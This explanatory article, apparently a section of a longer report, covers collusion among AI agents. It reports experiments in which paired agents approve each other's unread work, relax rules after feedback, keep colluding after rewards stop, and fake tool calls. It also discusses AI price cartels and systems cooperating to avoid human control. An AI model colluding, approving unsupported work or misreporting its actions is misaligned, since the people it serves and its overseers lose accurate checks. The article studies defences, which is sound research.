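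A much larger reward would backfire, because above 30 points the pair could profit by colluding on purpose and taking turns to report it. Idowu and colleagues warn about this and about agents that file false reports against competitors.

Audits can include tests that a human cartel would rarely face. For example, a firm can replay an old episode with one message removed to see whether the coordination continues. Idowu and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, so that agents can't learn to predict them and behave well only then.

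Market design can make a cartel harder to maintain. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can undercut the others without their noticing immediately. In the earlier cartel model, eight sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 can sustain a high price if they notice a cut after one period, but not if it takes them two. Fast software makes this defence much weaker. If sellers reprice every hour and have a discount factor of 0.999, a price cut would have to stay hidden for 134 hours, or more than five days, to break the cartel.

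The comparison with human cartels fails in several ways. Investigators can often trace a human decision to a particular manager, but they would find it very hard to determine which part of a model's training led to a collusive choice. Bans are also easier to evade, because a developer can change a banned model slightly and enter it as a new one. Leniency for members who confess assumes that they know they are in a cartel, so it doesn't work on an agent that has learned a collusive habit without representing it as collusion. And because models share training data, similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a deal than it would be among people.

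### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

Penalties for bad results are also hard to set at the right size. In the work-checking game, where the complete log never arrives, the feedback counts every rejection of correct work as a mistake. Luo and colleagues asked how severe a penalty for approving faulty work would have to be to offset this. Suppose an approval without the log earns 1 point if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ points if it is faulty. A rejection loses 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is faulty. If the work is correct with probability p, blind approval pays better whenever

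λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The extra penalty λ must exceed about 11 if 87% of the work is correct, and 196 if 99% is correct. The penalty has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks, because faulty work is rarer.

The PROVE training method avoids this problem by making an agent's reward depend on whether it has the required evidence. With the complete log, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Without it, a rejection earns nothing and an approval loses 1 point, even if the work is correct. An agent without the log therefore does better by rejecting, whatever the value of p.

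Luo and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. During training, the agents still saw the original feedback, which marked their correct rejections as wrong. The training software compared each step with the same step in other runs of the same tasks and reinforced the better ones. It scored a message by both agents' verdicts, a private reflection by the agent's next verdict, and work on a task by whether the answer was right.

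The last of these kept the agents competent. After four rounds of training, agents trained with it solved 86.7% of their tasks and colluded in 8.3% of episodes, while agents trained without it solved 80.8% and colluded in 25.0%.

After all twelve rounds of training, collusion had fallen to 1.0% of episodes, as described earlier, while task success was almost unchanged (86.5%, compared with 87.0% before). The training also remained effective when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule, or halved or doubled the message limit. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted unread work in only 8.5% of its verdicts, so one sound reviewer can block joint approval. It didn't reform its partner, which accepted unread work in 69.0% of its own verdicts.

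The agents' private reflections help explain the change. When told that a rejection was wrong, untrained agents relaxed the rule in their reflections 78% of the time, and 72% of those reflections led to an unsupported approval in the next episode. For trained agents, the figures were 32% and 9%. These figures are approximate because Luo and colleagues identified the reflections by keywords.

When the complete log arrived, agents trained with PROVE accepted the work 92.3% of the time, about as often as before training, so PROVE did not simply teach the model to reject everything. But even when the channel could carry the log, 33.0% of their verdicts were approvals that the check counted as unsupported by it, down from 47.5%. In nearly two-thirds of the trained agents' unsupported approvals, the log had arrived almost complete or in a slightly different format.

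The method needs a rule that software can check against evidence, and a check that the agents cannot tamper with. Luo and colleagues point out that agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face faked tool calls in their own transcripts. The purchasing firm could train its agents on whether they had received a warehouse scan before paying. Training them on whether they had treated a supplier fairly would be much harder, because no file would show that.

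### Removing the reward, a partner or the memory

Retraining is not always possible, and a firm may discover the habit only after it has formed. Cahyono tested ways to end it, using the same game with code-analysis tasks. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents that had already twice accepted each other's work without reading it. He then resumed each history several times with a different change, usually for five more episodes, so that he could compare how the same pair behaved under each change. The table gives the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted work without reading it.

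| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
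| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Only past chat removed, reward stopped | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Only private reflections removed, reward stopped | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Only reasons for verdicts removed, reward stopped | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude once in ten episodes, so the reward started the collusion, but the collusion continued after the reward ended. The agents' instruction to maximise their reward does not seem to explain why it continued. When Cahyono removed that instruction for GPT-6-Luna, the collusion rate was 59%, about the same as with the notice alone.

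More surprisingly, most pairs kept colluding even with 10 points deducted for each unsupported approval. Under this penalty, an agent's own approval earned an average of 10p − 10, which is never positive, and a rejection earned 10(1 − p), which is never negative, so complying was at least as profitable at any level of accuracy. The pairs had only four episodes to learn from the penalty and were given no explanation for the lower score. An audit message that named the violation helped GPT-6-Luna a great deal and the other two models much less.

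With the reward stopped and one agent replaced, the remaining agent still accepted unread work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The two agents never both accepted in the same episode, but only because the newcomer refused. If the purchasing firm measured only joint approvals, it would wrongly conclude that replacing one agent had completely solved the problem.

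While the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, the two agents accepted together at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, this happened in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs developed the habit in every run, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer was from a different model, the habit still re-formed in 69 of 90 runs.

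Wiping both memories ended collusion in all three models, but only when the reward was also switched off. Partial wipes were unreliable. Removing the chat ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna and had no effect in DeepSeek, while in Gemini the result depended on how the collusion had begun. Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work still did so in 96% of episodes without the chat, compared with 22% for the other pairs. Cahyono suggests that the agreements also survived elsewhere in memory, such as in the reasons for verdicts. This explanation is tentative because only five Gemini pairs had an open agreement.

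A full wipe also destroys the agents' useful experience. The purchasing agents would forget which suppliers deliver late. If the firm kept marking them down for late payments, they could also soon learn to approve unread files again.

### Repairing the cause

Last, Cahyono removed the message limit so that the agents could send complete logs, and told them about the change. He also planted faulty work for one agent to review over three episodes. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

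This is good evidence about what the agents had learned, which seems to be that a summary was good enough when nothing better could reach them. If they had made a pact to approve each other's work regardless of quality, or had merely fallen into the habit of writing "accept", they should have approved the faulty work as well. Once the log fitted, the rule and the original reward both favoured rejecting faulty work, so the conflict that had produced the collusion was gone.

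Cahyono did not test whether the old behaviour would return if the limit came back. His rates may overstate how persistent collusion generally is, because he chose pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes.

The purchasing firm could apply this result fairly easily. If its agents approve payments without reading the delivery file because the file is too long to send, the firm should let them open it directly, then plant a few faulty invoices to test whether the agents reject them. A price cartel can't be fixed this way, because its members collude to earn their principals more through high prices, and nobody can remove that cause while telling the agents to maximise profit.

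### Different systems and opposing roles

A firm can also choose a group of AI systems that is less likely to collude. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), argues that people could safely use even superintelligent question-answering systems without trusting any of them. Collusion becomes harder, he says, as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles, and usually as their number grows. They could act as auditors, competitors, specialists or red teams, which deliberately look for weaknesses. He concludes that collusion among advanced AI systems is not inevitable, even if nobody has first aligned them with human values.

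Even if some groups of this kind would not collude, critics can doubt that a firm could recognise one. A very capable system might also realise it shares an interest with the others, such as avoiding human control, and predict their choices well enough to cooperate without communicating. Groups of two seem especially vulnerable, since collusion takes only one agreement. Neither side has proved its case. Drexler needs only to show that suitable groups can be built, while anyone who says collusion is inevitable must rule out every design.

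So far, experiments offer little evidence that mixing different models reduces collusion. In the market run by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of different models without a rule had an average collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs running on the same model. However, Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which more sellers and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

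But Drexler's argument depends mainly on differences in agents' roles, incentives and information, rather than in their brand of model. Both firms in the market had the same role and could gain by dividing the market between them. For a closer test, the purchasing firm could let one agent approve payments, reward a second for finding bad approvals, and give a third only the warehouse scans. The second agent would then lose by staying silent, unless the first offered it a large enough bribe.

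Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove something related about AI providers that compete for a user's attention. None of the providers needs to share the user's goals. Instead, the user's preferences must lie close to a weighted combination of the providers' preferences. If U₁ to U_k are the values that the k providers place on each possible action and u is the user's value, the condition is

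|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. The weights w can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the error allowed.

For example, a doctor chooses among drugs A, B and C, which would give a patient 8, 6 and 5 points of benefit. Each drug's maker sponsors one AI model, which overvalues that maker's drug by 4 points. The model sponsored by B's maker values the drugs at 8, 10 and 5, and would recommend B. But the three models' average values are 9⅓, 7⅓ and 6⅓, each 1⅓ above the patient's benefit, so the biases cancel out and the condition holds with no error. If all three models favoured B by 4 points, every weighted combination would still rank B above A, and the condition would fail.

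The providers each commit to a way of conversing with the user, who knows these commitments and responds as well as she can. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, no provider can gain by changing its commitment alone. The main theorem is that if a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to her best action, she does as well in every such equilibrium as she would with that model. A second theorem covers a less strategic user who usually picks the best action. A third covers a user who tests all the providers and then uses only the best one.

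Collina and colleagues also checked whether real preferences satisfy the condition. They asked a model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then produced up to 100 rephrased versions of its prompt to imitate imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of these versions matched the original judgements substantially better than any single version. Some advantage was certain, because each single version is a possible combination, but the size of the advantage is encouraging.

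The theorem supports Drexler's hope that useful help can come from systems that nobody fully trusts, but it doesn't show that they won't collude. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but several might gain by changing together. The providers also commit once, whereas the price cartels depended on repeated sales and the threat of retaliation. If the three drug makers could agree to take turns recommending one another's products, the guarantee would no longer apply.

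### Identities, registries and tests of groups

Most of these measures work best inside one organisation, which can change its agents' rewards and memories at will. Reid and colleagues explain that when agents belong to different organisations, the available controls rely more on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. They identify gaps in agent identity standards and in evaluations of multi-agent systems, both of which other controls depend on.

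The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) makes a similar case, warning that current risk frameworks are not equipped for interactions between systems from different organisations. The foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI, wrote the memo after a workshop with the Brookings Institution. Its seminar *When AI Agents Meet*, which followed the workshop, proposes five actions: evaluate, identify, monitor, report and incentivise. The Tech Policy Press article *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* recommends model registries, unique IDs for AI systems and central reporting of incidents.

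Lasting IDs, model registries and central incident reports could fill some of the gaps between enforcement against human cartels and enforcement against AI agents. A lasting ID would make it harder for a fined agent to return under another name. If a registry recorded which model each agent runs on, a market operator could see that eight sellers with identical prices all use the same model. A firm could check central incident reports to learn whether an agent it is about to hire has colluded elsewhere.

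The evidence for these controls is uneven. The simulated market tested graduated penalties directly, but it assumed stable identities, since no firm could leave and come back under a new name. The support for IDs and registries is therefore still mainly argument. An ID also helps the overseer more than it changes the agents' behavior. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new, they kept accepting work without reading it almost exactly as often as agents that did not know.

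Several evaluations of groups suggest how to design one. The test has to last several episodes, with the agents' real memory and reward in place. In Cahyono's experiment, new agents always began by rejecting unread work, so a short test would have passed every pair. The firm can test its seven purchasing agents this way, but not a supplier's agent that they meet on the open internet. It also can't wipe that agent's memory, and one partner that remembers an old arrangement may be enough to revive it while the agents are still rewarded for it, even if the firm has wiped its own agents' memories.
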